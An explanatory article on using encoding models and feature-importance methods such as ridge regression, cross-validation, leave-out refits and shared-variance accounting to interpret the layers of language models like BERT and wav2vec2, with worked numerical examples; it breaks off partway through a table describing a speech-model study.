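# Interpreting the layers of language models with encoding models and feature importance

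## What it means to predict a layer from linguistic features

An encoding model of a language model is a regression that predicts the numbers in one of the language model's layers from labelled properties of the text, such as the tense of the verb or whether the subject is singular. Researchers use it to describe layers. If tense accounts for a larger share of the variation in layer 5 than in layer 10, then layer 5 separates past-tense from present-tense sentences more strongly, relative to everything else that varies there. The approach comes from neuroscience, where the regression predicts brain activity. Probing, a more familiar technique, does the reverse by using a classifier to predict the property from the numbers.

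### Layers, units and features

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists in turn, with each layer recomputing every token's list using the lists of other tokens. The model uses the last layer's output to predict the next word or a missing one. The list for one token at one layer is a *layer vector* (called a "hidden state" or "embedding" in many papers), and each number in it is a *unit*. The base version of BERT, a 2018 Google model used in much of this research, has 12 layers of 768 units, so it produces 9,216 numbers for each token.

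Analyzing whole sentences requires one vector per sentence. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2024) uses the vector at the last token, because in a left-to-right model only that position has access to the full sentence.

None of these numbers comes with a meaning attached. *Linguistic features* are labels that a linguist can give a sentence without ever running the model. Take "He smiles". Four features from the short sentences that Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, presented to BERT apply to it:

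| Feature | Label of "He smiles" | A sentence with a different label |
|---|---|---|
| Clause type | declarative | "Who smiles?" |
| Subject type | pronoun | "The boy smiles" |
| Tense | present | "He smiled" |
| Subject person | third | "I smile" |

The labels have to be converted to numbers for a regression, for instance 0 for present tense and 1 for past. Each sentence then has a short row of zeros and ones for its linguistic features and, in BERT, 768 numbers for its representation at a given layer.

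### Decoding and encoding

A *decoding probe* predicts the label from the 768 numbers. The researcher trains a classifier on the layer vectors of many sentences and checks how often it gets the tense of new sentences right. Accuracy well above chance means the layer contains information about tense in a form this kind of classifier can use. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) point out in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, writing about brain data, that a simple classifier makes the finding more specific. If a linear one succeeds, a weighted sum of the measured activity is enough to recover the property.

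An *encoding model* goes from the labels to the 768 numbers, and its score is a share of variation. Write $h_i$ for the layer vector of sentence $i$, $\hat h_i$ for the prediction and $\bar h$ for the average vector over all sentences. Then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat h_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the total variation of the layer vectors around their average, and the numerator is the variation that remains after prediction. The fraction, which equals $1 - R^2$, is called the *unexplained variance*. An $R^2$ of 0 means that predictions from the labels are no better than always predicting the average vector, and an $R^2$ of 1 means that the labels predict the layer vectors exactly.

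The score is meaningful only on held-out data, which are sentences not used to fit the regression. A regression with many features can match chance patterns in its training sentences and score very well on them. For this reason, Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025) insist on a separate test set in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, a tutorial for brain researchers. On a test set, $R^2$ falls below zero when the predictions are worse than the average vector would have been.

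Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish tests on new measurements of the same stimuli, on new stimuli from the same population, and on stimuli from a different population. The first kind adds nothing for a language model, because running the same sentence twice gives the same layer vector up to rounding. The test therefore needs new sentences. Its result holds only for the kind of sentence in the test set, so a good score on sentences like "He smiles" doesn't support a claim about newspaper prose.

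Brain researchers estimate how much of a signal repeats when the stimulus repeats, and treat that as the most any encoding model could explain. In a language model the ceiling is 100 percent, because there is no measurement noise. Anything left unexplained is due to properties missing from the feature list, a regression too simple for the relationship, or too few sentences to fit it well.

### A feature can be easy to decode and explain almost nothing

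The two directions can give very different impressions of the same feature. Suppose a feature has two values, each true of half the sentences, and switching between them moves the layer vector by a length of 1 in a fixed direction and changes nothing else. The feature then shifts each sentence by +½ or −½ from the midpoint along that direction, which adds a variance of (½)² = 0.25. If the layer's total variance, summed over all units, is 100, an encoding model with only this feature reaches an $R^2$ of 0.25 percent.

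If nothing else varies along that direction, a probe that projects each vector onto it and splits the projections at the midpoint classifies every sentence correctly.

So probe accuracy depends on how much the vectors vary along the useful direction for other reasons, while $R^2$ depends on how much they vary in the layer as a whole. If other properties of the sentences also spread the vectors along that direction, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same cut sorts only about 69 percent of the sentences correctly. The $R^2$ stays at 0.25 percent as long as the total variance is still 100. It also depends on the choice of sentences, because a shift of length $s$ adds a variance of $p(1-p)s^2$, where $p$ is the share of sentences with one of the two values. The same shift adds only 0.09 for a feature true of one sentence in ten.

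Two features that a network has learned equally well can explain very different shares of a layer's variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small four-layer network to report two yes-or-no features of a string of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network reported both perfectly on inputs held out from training, and both played the same role in the output, since each determined one yes-or-no answer. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann then regressed the last layer before the output on each feature separately and scored the fit on held-out inputs. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the experiment in which the easy feature explains over 50 percent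 of the variance in that layer and the hard one around 5 percent.

Part of the gap comes from which feature the network learns first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, though the easy feature still dominated. This was a toy network, but they report similar biases in transformers, the architecture behind BERT and most current language models.

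$R^2$ measures how prominent a feature is in a layer, and prominence can depend partly on training history. A less prominent feature can still matter, because a later layer can use a small shift along a direction with little variance. In the toy network, the hard feature mattered to the output as much as the easy one. Prominence is still a reasonable first guess at importance. Jalouzot and colleagues argue in their BERT study that the features which separate sentences most in a layer are probably the important ones, because sentences that lie far apart can have very different effects on later computation.

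### From brains to language models

Neuroscientists developed encoding models for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (Naselaris, Kay and colleagues, 2011) uses a 2008 study from the same laboratory as its main example. Volunteers looked at photographs of natural scenes. The researchers described each photograph by its local patterns of light and dark at many positions, orientations and scales, and used linear regression to predict the response of each voxel in the visual cortex from these features. The fitted models then predicted responses to photographs that had not been used to fit them.

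In the same year, Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues did something similar for words in *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns* (2008). They described each noun by how often it occurs with each of 25 common verbs, then used those frequencies to predict fMRI activity for nouns whose scans the model had not been trained on.

Language models entered as a source of better features. For a 2018 conference paper, Jain and Huth, in *Incorporating Context into Language Encoding Models for fMRI*, used recordings of six people listening to eleven spoken stories. They ran the transcripts through a three-layer language model and predicted each voxel from the layer vectors. These predictions beat those from fixed word vectors, which ignore context, in nearly every brain area, and they improved as the model got more preceding words to work with. (The idea was not entirely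 new: an earlier study had used a language model to predict magnetic recordings of the brain during reading.)

Jain, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation*, contrast layer vectors with the older zero-or-one features, such as "this word describes an action", which anyone can interpret. Layer vectors predict brain activity far better, but nobody can readily say what they represent. Encoding models of language models address this problem by using the interpretable features as predictors again, this time to predict the layer vector instead of brain activity.

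A paper with "encoding model" in its title is still most likely about predicting brain activity, which makes studies that predict a model's layers harder to find. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual*, for example, includes 768-number vectors from the language model GPT among its predictors of activity in the cerebellum. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) likewise use "encoding performance" to mean how well a layer predicts brain recordings. A reader can quickly tell the two kinds of study apart by checking whether the layer is the regression's input or its target.

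### Why reverse the probe

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) calls its encoding model an "encoding probe" and gives two reasons for predicting a layer from linguistic features rather than predicting the features from the layer, as is usual.

Probe scores for different features have no common scale. In a speech model, Shen and colleagues could decode the speaker's identity with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, each at its best layer and with all classes weighted equally. These scores don't show that the speaker's identity contributes more to the layers, because the two tasks have different numbers of classes and differ in difficulty. Even after correcting for chance, accuracy doesn't measure a feature's contribution. In an encoding model, both features predict the same activations, so the researcher can remove each feature in turn and directly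 compare how much the unexplained variance rises.

Encoding models also help when features are correlated. Many English words are almost always nouns or almost always verbs, so a probe that recovers grammatical category from a layer may be relying on information about which word it is. The probe's accuracy alone cannot show whether it is. An encoding model can include both word identity and grammatical category. Removing the category makes the prediction worse if the category adds something that word identity does not, and otherwise leaves it as good as before. When two features overlap heavily, removing either one may barely affect the prediction because the other supplies much of the same information, so Shen and colleagues recommend also removing both at once.

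I would not make this second advantage exclusive to encoding models, because probing has a partial answer of its own.

Conditional probing, which John Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives the probe a control variable, such as word identity, alongside the layer vector. An encoding model includes many such controls in a single fit and estimates how much each one contributes.

Encoding models in neuroscience usually predict one voxel at a time, and the direct equivalent in a language model is to predict one unit at a time. Kriegeskorte and Douglas object that separate fits do not combine evidence across channels and treat variation that the channels share as if it were independent. A language model has no scanner noise, but many of its units share variation from properties outside the feature list, which has much the same effect.

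A feature that can be decoded perfectly from a whole layer may be hard to detect in any single unit. Suppose the layer in the earlier calculation has 768 units, with its total variance of 100 divided equally among them and the shift of length 1 spread evenly. Each unit then shifts by about 0.036, a tenth of its standard deviation, and the feature explains 0.25 percent of each unit's variance. If the whole shift were in one unit with a variance of 1, the feature would explain 25 percent of that unit's variance and be hard to miss. Jalouzot and colleagues therefore predict the distances between layer vectors, which depend on all units at once, with what they call a metric-learning encoding model.

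### The steps of an analysis

1. Choose sentences, label their linguistic features, and check which features vary together.
2. Run the sentences through the language model and store the layer vectors.
3. For each layer, fit an encoding model to the layer vectors or to the distances between them.
4. Score its predictions on held-out sentences.
5. Make one feature at a time uninformative, for example by shuffling its values, and record the loss of accuracy as that feature's importance.
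6. Collect the importances into a profile of each layer, and compare profiles across layers and models.
7. Repeat the analysis on controls, such as an untrained copy of the model.
8. Change the activity inside the layer and observe what happens to the model's output.

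## Choosing the sentences, the features and the vectors

An encoding model can separate the effects of two features only if one sometimes varies without the other. If tense and sentence length always change together in the data, the regression can't show which of them affects the layer vectors. The choice of sentences therefore largely determines what a layer profile can show.

### Generated sentences and natural text

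The simplest way to make features vary independently is to generate the sentences. The researcher writes a small grammar, which is a set of templates with slots for nouns and verbs, and fills the slots in many combinations. The template and the chosen words determine every label, so nobody has to annotate anything. For their BERT study, Jalouzot and colleagues built four datasets this way:

| Dataset | Sentences | Features | Example |
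|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences | 522 | 9 | "Which princess sang?" |
| Relative clauses | 7,680 | 14 | "The woman who sees the princess admires the actress." |
| Long-range agreement | 7,680 | 14 | "The woman near the princesses sees the actress." |
| Large (all of these plus other constructions) | 3,120 | 25 | "Everyone sees himself." |

The relative-clause set crosses two properties. *Attachment site* is the noun that the relative clause describes. A clause attached to the main subject interrupts the main clause (center-embedded), and one attached to the object comes at the end (peripheral). *Relative clause type* is the role of "who" inside the relative clause, either subject or object. Jalouzot and colleagues reused the set in slightly simplified form, with 12 features, to compare 43 language models, and illustrate it with these sentences:

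| | Subject relative | Object relative |
|---|---|---|
| Center-embedded | The woman *who sees the girl* likes the queen. | The woman *who the girl sees* likes the queen. |
| Peripheral | The woman sees the girl *who likes the queen*. | The woman likes the girl *who the queen sees*. |

All four examples contain the same nine words in different orders, so neither length nor vocabulary can explain a difference between them. The number, gender and frequency of the nouns vary within each of the four types, and the 12 features are nearly uncorrelated.

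Balancing the features limits how much of English the sentences cover. Two kinds of relative clause in two positions are a tiny part of it, and Jalouzot and colleagues say their conclusions still need testing on natural text. Adding constructions makes the features harder to balance. The large dataset includes clauses under "know" ("John knows that...") and quantified subjects such as "everyone", and it is the only one of the four in which strong correlations between features remain. This is probably because some features exist only in some constructions. For example, a sentence without a relative clause has no attachment site.

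Natural text covers far more constructions, but its features are often correlated. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) studied probes that recover which words in a sentence are grammatically linked. They trained the probes on 16,622 hand-annotated sentences from the web, in which a large share of linked words are neighbors. The probes tended to favor words that were close together, whether or not they were linked.

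To measure how the distance between words affects probes, Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 controlled sentences. Adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separate the subject from the verb without adding a second noun that a probe could mistake for the subject. A distance of three words lowered the probes' accuracy on the subject-verb link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. These were decoding probes, but the same overlap between closeness and grammatical linkage would affect an encoding model fitted to the same web text.

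Some datasets combine the two approaches. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026) describes test problems built from natural examples through manual editing and automatic expansion, which takes a lot of expert labor. For most analyses, it is more practical to fit the encoding model on a generated set, where the model can separate the features, and then check whether the main findings hold on natural sentences.

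### Low-level rivals belong on the feature list

A researcher studying syntax also has to include features that have nothing to do with syntax, and word frequency is the best-documented example. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, found that the BERT vectors of common and rare words differ in geometry, enough to make two words look more or less similar than human judges rate them. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the vectors of rare words are easier to identify and less varied. If the past-tense verbs in a dataset are rarer than the present-tense ones, part of the effect of frequency will look like an effect of tense in an encoding model without a frequency feature.

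Shared vocabulary has a similar effect, including in current models. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested models from the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, among others, on sets of three sentences. Each set had a starting sentence (such as "The dog chased the cat"), a paraphrase ("It was the cat that the dog chased"), and a sentence with nearly the same words but a different meaning ("The cat chased the dog"). A layer passes if the starting sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the third sentence. Failures occurred at all depths, but less often in the later layers. If "queen" appears mostly in center-embedded sentences, the word alone will make the vectors for those sentences more similar, so each noun should appear about equally often with each value of each feature.

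Published feature lists need the same checks. Jalouzot and colleagues list nine features for the short sentences: whether the sentence is a question or a declarative, its tense, the verb's frequency, and the subject's type, gender, number, animacy, person and frequency. They don't list sentence length, which can change with subject type, as in "He smiles" (two words) and "The boy smiles" (three). The importance measured for subject type on this dataset may therefore partly reflect length.

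A profile covers only the features that someone labelled, and some omissions do more harm than others. An omitted property that is unrelated to the listed features only adds to the unexplained variance. If the property is correlated with a listed feature, its effect is attributed to that feature, and this error can't be detected from the profile.

### A confound that no statistic can undo

Suppose every question in a dataset begins with "who" and no statement does. The feature "is a question" and the feature "begins with 'who'" then have identical columns of zeros and ones. Say that going from "He will smile" to "Who will smile?" moves the layer vector by 3 along some direction. An encoding model with a weight $a$ for questions and a weight $b$ for "who" fits this perfectly whenever

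$$a + b = 3$$

The weights could be 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 5 and −2, and the predictions would be the same on every sentence in the dataset, including held-out ones. Adding ten thousand more "who" questions would not determine which weights are right, and neither would a better regression or a more careful importance measure.

One new type of sentence solves the problem:

| Sentence | Question | Begins with "who" | Position along the direction |
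|---|---|---|---|
| He will smile | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Who will smile? | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Will he smile? | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row gives $a = 1$, and therefore $b = 2$, so most of the apparent effect of questions came from the word "who". All three sentences have three words, so length can't explain the differences between them. The question mark still could, because both questions end with one and the statement doesn't. Removing the final punctuation from every sentence fixes this.

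The short-sentence dataset has this confound because its template for questions is "who" or "which" plus an optional noun and a verb, so every question begins with one of those two words. Clause type was the most important feature in every layer of BERT on this dataset, but we can't tell from these sentences whether the layers separate questions from statements or merely sentences with a question word from those without one. An early version of the model comparison, by Salle, Jalouzot and colleagues (2024), included questions without a question word, such as "do you sing".

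### Turning labels into numbers

The way to code a feature depends on its type and on what the encoding model predicts. If the model predicts activations, a feature with two categories needs one column of zeros and ones. A feature with three or more needs a column for each category, with a 1 in the column that applies and zeros in the others (*one-hot* coding). Coding first, second and third person as 1, 2 and 3 in a single column would force a linear model to place the second person exactly halfway between the other two.

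A metric-learning encoding model predicts distances, so it needs the difference in each feature for each pair of sentences. For a categorical feature, the difference is 0 if the two sentences have the same value and 1 if they don't. "The woman who sees the girl likes the queen" and "The women who the girl sees like the queen" differ by 1 on subject number and on relative clause type, and by 0 on attachment site and subject gender.

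For ordered features, the size of the difference between two values matters. The simplified relative-clause set gives noun frequencies on the Zipf scale, a base-10 logarithm, with five values from 4.86 to 5.82, so the most common noun is about nine times as frequent as the rarest. Jalouzot and colleagues' BERT study treated every feature as a category, which makes 4.86 as different from 5.17 as from 5.82. In their comparison of 43 models, they report using the absolute difference for ordered features, which preserves the gaps. Because there are only five values, two sentences with equal subject frequency will often have the same subject noun, so the frequency feature may partly measure word identity.

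Some properties need a whole vector to represent them. Shen and colleagues represent each word's form and meaning with 100 numbers from fastText, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore context. Large blocks of features have an advantage over small ones. When Shen and colleagues compressed the 100 numbers to 25, the size of their acoustic block, the word vectors kept on average about 57 percent of their measured contribution to a speech model's layers, and with 10 numbers about 29 percent. Comparing word vectors with a handful of grammar labels therefore can't show that vocabulary matters more than grammar. It is safer to compare the same block across layers or models.

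Researchers also have to decide how to code features that don't apply to an item. For example, the items in the early version of the model comparison are single words, and "the" has no tense. If "no tense" counts as a value of its own, the tense feature also separates verbs from determiners and so overlaps with part of speech.

### Checking the correlations

The usual check is a table of correlations between all pairs of features. For an encoding model of distances, the relevant correlations are those between pairwise differences, which is what Jalouzot and colleagues report. They look smaller than correlations between the labels themselves. Take two features with two values each, coded +1 and −1, with each value true of half the sentences. If the labels $x$ and $y$ have correlation $r$, then for two randomly chosen sentences $i$ and $j$ the correlation between the differences is

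$$E[x_i x_j\, y_i y_j] = E[x_i y_i]\,E[x_j y_j] = r^2$$

A correlation of 0.7 between labels thus becomes 0.49 between differences. The chart in the BERT study prints only numbers above 0.5, so it would print none for this pair. Both tables are worth checking before fitting both kinds of encoding model to the same sentences.

Neither table shows when a feature depends on two others together. In the agreement dataset, the subject and the noun next to it can match in number ("the woman near the actress") or differ ("the woman near the princesses"). The numbers of the two nouns together determine whether they match, but in a balanced set, matching has zero correlation with the number of either noun. Counting the sentences for every combination of two or three features reveals such dependencies, because some combinations will have no sentences.

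For features with many values or several columns, a small regression can replace the correlation table. Shen and colleagues tried to predict each grammatical feature from the fastText vectors. They recovered the part of speech for 63 percent of the items, but explained only about 1 percent of the variance in word position and 3 percent in tree depth. In their data, part of speech is the grammatical feature that overlaps most with vocabulary.

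Jalouzot's software, *Metric Learning Encoding Models (MLEMs)*, includes a function that plots the correlations between differences. It reads a table with one column of sentences and treats every other column as a linguistic feature, so it would also treat a leftover column of sentence numbers as a feature.

### Which vector stands for a sentence

BERT adds a special token called CLS to the start of every input. Jalouzot and colleagues' BERT study uses this token's vector to represent the whole sentence, because BERT's original training included a task that used the token to judge whether one passage followed another. BERT's layers can draw on words on both sides of a token, so the CLS vector can reflect everything that comes after it.

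Jalouzot's software takes the first token by default. A user who switches from BERT to a left-to-right model such as GPT-2 without changing that setting gets vectors that depend only on the first token of each sentence. The comparison of 43 models uses the last token, which in the relative-clause set is always the period. This helps because the token is the same in every sentence, but the word before it varies. Of the four sentence types, only the peripheral object relative ("...who the queen sees") ends in a verb. If a final verb shifts the period's vector by some amount, an encoding model without interactions assigns half of that shift to attachment site and half to relative clause type.

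Jalouzot and colleagues also tried joining the vectors of all tokens into one long vector, and gave it up because the identity of particular tokens drove the distances. The arithmetic suggests why. The squared distance between two joined vectors is the sum of the squared distances at each position:

$$\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 = \sum_t \lVert h_{i,t} - h_{j,t} \rVert^2$$

Each position where the two sentences have different words adds a term, and when several nouns and verbs vary freely, those terms can outweigh a difference in structure.

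Averaging the token vectors is a common compromise. In the three-sentence test, Rizwan and colleagues found that averages were generally better than the last token's vector at placing paraphrases closer together than sentences with similar wording. The advantage was clear on a dataset that swaps names and other entities, and usually smaller on one that changes attributes and relations. This supports averaging for questions about meaning, but it is weaker evidence for questions about syntax in a left-to-right model, because the average includes positions before the structure is complete.

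The alternative to using sentence vectors is to analyze tokens. Shen and colleagues sampled from audiobook recordings and their transcripts, taking up to 10 tokens per utterance for BERT and up to 15 frames (short stretches of sound) for the speech models. This gave about 180,000 tokens and 230,000 frames. Each token or frame gets the labels of the word it belongs to, and an automatic parser supplies the grammatical labels. Repeating the sampling with ten other random seeds hardly changed the unexplained variance.

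Sampling tokens works on any text and avoids having to choose a summary vector, but it emphasizes local properties. Shen and colleagues warn that frames may under-represent long-distance structure. Tokens from one sentence also share labels such as sentence length and the total depth of the syntax tree, so they are not independent. Keeping all tokens of a sentence together in either the training set or the test set is safest.

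## Predicting activations by regression

The researcher now has two tables with one row per sentence or token. The *feature matrix* $X$ has $n$ rows and $p$ columns of coded labels. The matrix of layer vectors, $H$, has the same $n$ rows and one column per unit, so 768 columns for BERT. Fitting an encoding model means finding a weight matrix $B$ that makes $XB$ close to $H$.

### Ridge regression

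Researchers usually first subtract each column's mean in both tables, so that the regression only models differences between sentences. Each row of $B$ then belongs to one feature column and holds 768 numbers. If tense is coded 0 for present and 1 for past, its row is the estimated shift in the layer vector from present to past when the other features stay the same. This shift is the same for singular and plural subjects unless the researcher adds a column for the product of tense and number.

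Ordinary least squares picks the $B$ with the smallest squared error. It runs into trouble when columns repeat each other, and one-hot coding guarantees that they do: the columns for first, second and third person always add up to 1, so any one of them follows from the other two, and infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights,

$$\hat B = \arg\min_B \; \lVert H - XB \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert^2$$

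where the double bars stand for the sum of all squared entries once squared, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution has a closed form:

$$\hat B = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top H$$

As Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer explain in their textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), adding $\lambda$ along the diagonal makes the inverse exist even when $X^\top X$ has none, and stabilizes it when columns are strongly correlated. The inverse doesn't involve $H$, so one inversion serves all 768 units. Each unit gets the same weights as it would in a separate regression with the same penalty. (Decoding probes can use the same formula with the tables swapped, as in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), where the layer vectors are the input and one-hot labels the target.)

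The penalty depends on the size of the weights, so the scale of each column matters. A word-position column that runs from 1 to 30 needs much smaller weights than a zero-or-one column to produce the same change in the prediction, so the penalty barely affects it. Dividing each column by its standard deviation removes this dependence on units.

Ridge weights are a poor guide to importance. For example, suppose two standardized features have a correlation of 0.9 across 1,000 sentences, and a unit's activation equals the first feature and doesn't depend on the second. The correct weights are 1 and 0. With $\lambda = 100$, ridge regression keeps 95 percent of the weight on the features' sum but only 50 percent of the weight on their difference, because the difference varies little in the data. The fitted weights are 0.725 and 0.225. The predictions still capture 98.5 percent of the unit's variance,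 but the feature with no effect has almost a third of the other's weight. The analysis therefore measures importance by how the predictions change when a feature is removed, rather than by the weights.

### Choosing the penalty

If $\lambda$ is too small the regression fits chance patterns, and if it's too large it flattens real effects. The standard way to choose it is *K-fold cross-validation*, which uses only the training sentences:

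1. Divide the training sentences at random into K groups (folds), usually 5 or 10.
2. For each candidate $\lambda$, fit the regression on all folds but one and measure the error on the fold left out. Repeat until every fold has had its turn.
3. Average the errors for each candidate and keep the $\lambda$ with the lowest average.
4. Fit once more on all the training sentences with that $\lambda$, and only then score the test set.

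Shen and colleagues tried nine penalties from 0.001 to 100,000, each ten times the last. With five folds, that would take 45 fits for each combination of layer and feature set, but the closed form makes them quick to compute.

For ridge regression, the error from leaving out one row at a time can be computed from a single fit per candidate penalty. *Cross-Modal Prediction of fNIRS Haemodynamics From Infra-Slow EEG* (2026), a brain-recording study, uses this method to pick one penalty for all outputs. The method suits data with one row per sentence. When the rows are tokens, the rest of the sentence stays in the training data, so the estimated error is too small and the chosen penalty will tend to be too weak. Folds made of whole sentences avoid this problem.

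The ridge penalty has a larger effect when there is less data. For a standardized feature that is uncorrelated with the other features, ridge regression with $n$ samples and penalty $\lambda$ multiplies the least-squares weight by $n/(n+\lambda)$. A penalty of 100 shrinks the weight by about 16 percent with 522 sentences, but by less than a tenth of a percent with 180,000 tokens.

### What a single score hides

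The $R^2$ defined at the start pools all units, because it adds up squared errors over the whole layer before dividing. Written in terms of the units, with $v_j$ for the variance of unit $j$ and $R^2_j$ for its own score, it is a weighted average:

$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_j v_j R^2_j}{\sum_j v_j}$$

A unit with a hundred times the variance of another therefore counts a hundred times as much. Language models do have such units. In the models examined in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the most variable unit accounts for about 9 percent of a layer's total variance on average, and up to 17 percent in some models. The top five together account for about 19 percent. If all 768 units of a layer varied equally, any five would account for 0.65 percent.

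Suppose one unit accounts for 9 percent of the total variance and the other 767 units share the rest equally. One feature explains half of the first unit's variance and none of the variance in the others. A second feature explains 3 percent of the variance in each of the other 767 units.

| | Pooled $R^2$ | Plain average of the units' $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Feature in one large unit | 4.5% | 0.07% |
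| Feature spread over 767 units | 2.7% | 3.0% |

The two scores rank the features in opposite order, though neither is wrong. The pooled score measures how much of the layer's total variance a feature accounts for, while the plain average weights every unit equally, however little it varies. Both are called $R^2$, and the software default may not be the one a researcher has in mind. scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*, a widely used Python function, returns the plain average unless the user requests the variance-weighted version. A paper that reports $R^2$ for a layer should state which version it uses.

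Only a unit's variation across tokens affects the pooled score, so large values alone do not distort it. *BERT Busters* (2021) identifies two outlier units in the uncased base version of BERT, 308 and 381, and unit 308 has unusually large values in most layers. If a unit had the same large value for every token, subtracting the mean would reduce it to zero.

The 768 separate scores are worth keeping in any case, because a pooled contribution of 1 percent can mean a slight influence on all units or a strong one on a few, and groups of BERT's units specialize in particular features. A quick test for the influence of outliers is to cap the five most variable units at three standard deviations from their mean, as *Latent Performance Profiling* does for a different statistic, and see whether the ranking of features changes.

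### Removing a block and refitting

A *leave-out refit* measures what a feature adds to the others. It usually works on blocks, meaning groups of columns that belong together, such as the three columns for person or the 100 numbers of a word vector. The researcher fits the encoding model with all blocks, removes block $A$, fits again, and compares the unexplained variance (UV) on the same test sentences:

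$$\Delta_A = \mathrm{UV}(\text{all blocks except } A) - \mathrm{UV}(\text{all blocks})$$

If unexplained variance rises from 60 to 63 percent, block $A$ contributes 3 points beyond everything else on the list.

Refitting lets the remaining features explain as much as they can of what the removed ones explained. For the same reason, Shen and colleagues searched for a new penalty after every removal. *Phonemic segmentation of narrative speech in human cerebral cortex*, a brain study, instead kept the full model's penalties in all the smaller models, so that only the features differ. This is harmless if the penalty hardly matters, but it can mislead if each block of features has its own penalty. A block that the full model suppressed as redundant stays suppressed even after the block it overlapped with is removed, which makes the removed block's contribution look larger than it is.

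Separate penalties are otherwise a good idea for blocks of very different kinds. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, point out that the best penalty depends on a block's size, its internal correlations and how well it predicts, so a single $\lambda$ fits no block well. Banded ridge regression replaces the penalty term with a sum over blocks, $\sum_b \lambda_b \lVert B_b \rVert^2$. In their main example, which used 22 blocks to predict the brain activity of a person watching short films, the banded version predicted new data better than ordinary ridge regression. It also relied on fewer blocks, with an effective number between 1.0 and 3.7 for most well-predicted voxels, compared with 2.4 to 10.3 for ordinary ridge regression.

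### Shared variance is credited to neither feature

Suppose sentence length and syntax tree depth have a correlation of 0.8, and each shifts the layer vector by 1 per standard deviation along the same direction. If the layer's total variance is 36, the two features together explain 10 percent of it. Either one alone explains 9 percent, because it also predicts most of the other's effect.

Refitting the regression without length, and then without depth, gives each feature a contribution of 1 point. Removing both at once raises unexplained variance by 10 points, so 8 of the points they explain together appear in neither contribution. Someone who saw only the two separate results would conclude that the layer has little to do with length or depth.

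Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues give the bookkeeping in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (2026). For two blocks,

$$\text{unique}(A) = R^2_{A,B} - R^2_B, \qquad \text{shared}(A,B) = R^2_A + R^2_B - R^2_{A,B}$$

When the model also contains other blocks, the shared part is the rise after removing both blocks minus the rises after removing each one alone. Here that's 10 − 1 − 1 = 8.

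The shared part can also be negative. Let the two features push the layer vector in opposite directions, and make the total variance 4 so that together they again explain 10 percent:

| | Same direction | Opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | 10% | 10% |
| Either feature alone | 9% | 1% |
| Rise after removing one | 1 point | 9 points |
| Rise after removing both | 10 points | 10 points |
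| Shared | 8 points | −8 points |

In the second case, each feature masks the other, so neither predicts much until both are present. Their separate contributions add up to 18 points, although the total is only 10. Leave-out contributions are not shares of a total, so a chart that stacks them as if they were will show a sum that is too high or too low.

In natural language, the variance that blocks share is often larger than the variance each explains alone. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* fitted five blocks to brain activity, removed each in turn, and found that the variance more than one block could explain exceeded any block's unique share. Fully dividing the variance among $m$ blocks gives $2^m - 1$ parts and requires a separate regression for each combination of blocks. Five blocks need a manageable 31 regressions per layer,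 but twenty-two would need over four million. When there are many blocks, it makes sense to remove together only those that the correlation table shows to overlap.

Other methods make the contributions add up to the total $R^2$. Dupré la Tour and colleagues split the prediction into one part per block and compute how much of $R^2$ each part accounts for. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) uses Shapley values as an alternative to the leave-out refit. A block's Shapley value is its gain in $R^2$ averaged over all the orders in which the blocks could enter the model. Without a penalty, both methods give length and depth 5 points each, in both columns of the table. This divides the total fairly but doesn't identify the cause. If the layer responded to length alone, depth would still receive a Shapley value for variance it predicts only through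 its correlation with length.

### Speaker identity in speech models

Shen and colleagues' encoding probe study is the fullest application of the leave-out refit to language models so far. Their main models are BERT and three versions of wav2vec2, a speech model with 12 layers of 768 units that learned from 960 hours of audiobooks without transcripts. One version is the original (base), one has further training in speech recognition, and the third, which Shen and colleagues trained themselves, has further training in identifying speakers. They described the input with five blocks:

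| Block | Contents | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustics | pitch, loudness and other measurements of about 20 milliseconds of sound | 25 |
| Phonetics | the probability of each speech sound | one per sound |
| Speaker | who is reading | one per speaker |
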